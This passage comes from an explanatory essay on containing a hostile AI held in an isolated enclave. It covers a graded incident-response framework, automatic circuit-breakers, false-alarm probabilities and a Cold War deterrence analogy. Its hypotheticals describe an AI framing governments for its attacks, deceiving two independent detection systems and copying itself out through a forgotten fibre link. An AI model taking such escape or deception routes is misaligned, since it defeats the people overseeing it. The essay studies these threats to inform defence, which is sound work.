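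An enclave would make attacks easier to attribute in one respect, because everyone would already have a suspect. But a government that wanted to attack a rival could make the evidence point to the AI, and the AI could make its own attack look like a coalition member's work. If the members began blaming one another, the AI would gain something even if the attack did little damage. Players in the RAND exercise wanted to capture and examine versions of the AI, and an earlier copy might also help with attribution by showing investigators how the AI usually works.

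### Who decides, and how fast

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts possible responses into three classes according to how much they disrupt:

- **Class 0** affects no more than a single data centre. Operators monitor the AI more closely, isolate particular systems or use another AI against it.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure. Governments cut networks into separate parts, shut down groups of data centres and coordinate with other countries.
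- **Class 2** shuts down power and production over a wide area. It could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so it makes sense only if the alternative is even worse.

The framework also distinguishes accidents from hostile acts. If AI systems get out of control by interacting too fast, as trading programs can in a market crash, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. These interrupt the process so that people can investigate before operations resume. Against an AI working to defeat its opponents, the framework recommends steps that officials authorise one by one and keep in place until they are sure the threat has gone.

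Gruetzemacher wants people to eliminate a hostile AI before they lift the restrictions, because otherwise the danger returns. The only "surefire" alternative is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, which Gruetzemacher considers unlikely to happen. That is close to containing an enclave.

Official authorisation takes time, however, and a copy of the AI could leave through a forgotten fibre connection within minutes. Only an automatic system could cut the link in time, but it might act on a false alarm, so Gruetzemacher considers automatic responses generally unsuitable for Class 2.

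Suppose an automatic system checks every hour whether the enclave has started an attack, and wrongly concludes that it has once in 10,000 checks. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 58%. If the chance of a real attack is 1% a year, about 99 alarms in 100 will be false.

A 58% chance of a mistake each year is easy to accept if the alarm only disconnects a cable. But if the alarm launches missiles at the enclave, the system is much more likely to start a war than to respond to an attack. That risk would also make the AI more willing to attack. In the deterrence example, the AI needed a 45% chance of success before it would attack. If it also expected a 58% chance of an accidental strike in the coming year, that threshold would fall to about 19%.

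Requiring two independent systems to agree would make false alarms much rarer. If each system checked hourly and gave a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, the chance that both would give one in the same hour at some point in a year would be about one in 11,000. Petrov benefited from a check like this when the ground radar showed nothing. But an AI could try to deceive both systems at once, and a government that wanted the enclave destroyed might do the same.

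Gruetzemacher allows one exception to the rule against automatic Class 2 responses. If an AI had damaged people's ability to respond at all, circuit-breakers with extreme thresholds might be useful. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, which would let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if nuclear explosions had destroyed the leadership. It may have made Soviet leaders less hasty, because they no longer had to launch on an uncertain warning to be sure of retaliating. A circuit-breaker that waited for confirmed damage would also be much harder to set off by mistake than one that reacted to warnings. But it would not stop the first attack, and the damage from a pathogen might take weeks to appear.

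Machines should take only steps that people can quickly undo, and human leaders should decide on strikes. But many of the reversible steps would be unavailable in a crisis because the outsiders would have taken them already, perhaps by cutting the enclave's cables and blocking its satellite links to begin the quarantine. They could still disconnect their own power grids and hospitals from outside networks, or suspend rented servers on which a copy might be running. To give leaders several days to find out what had happened, they would have to prepare the grids and hospitals to run safely while disconnected.
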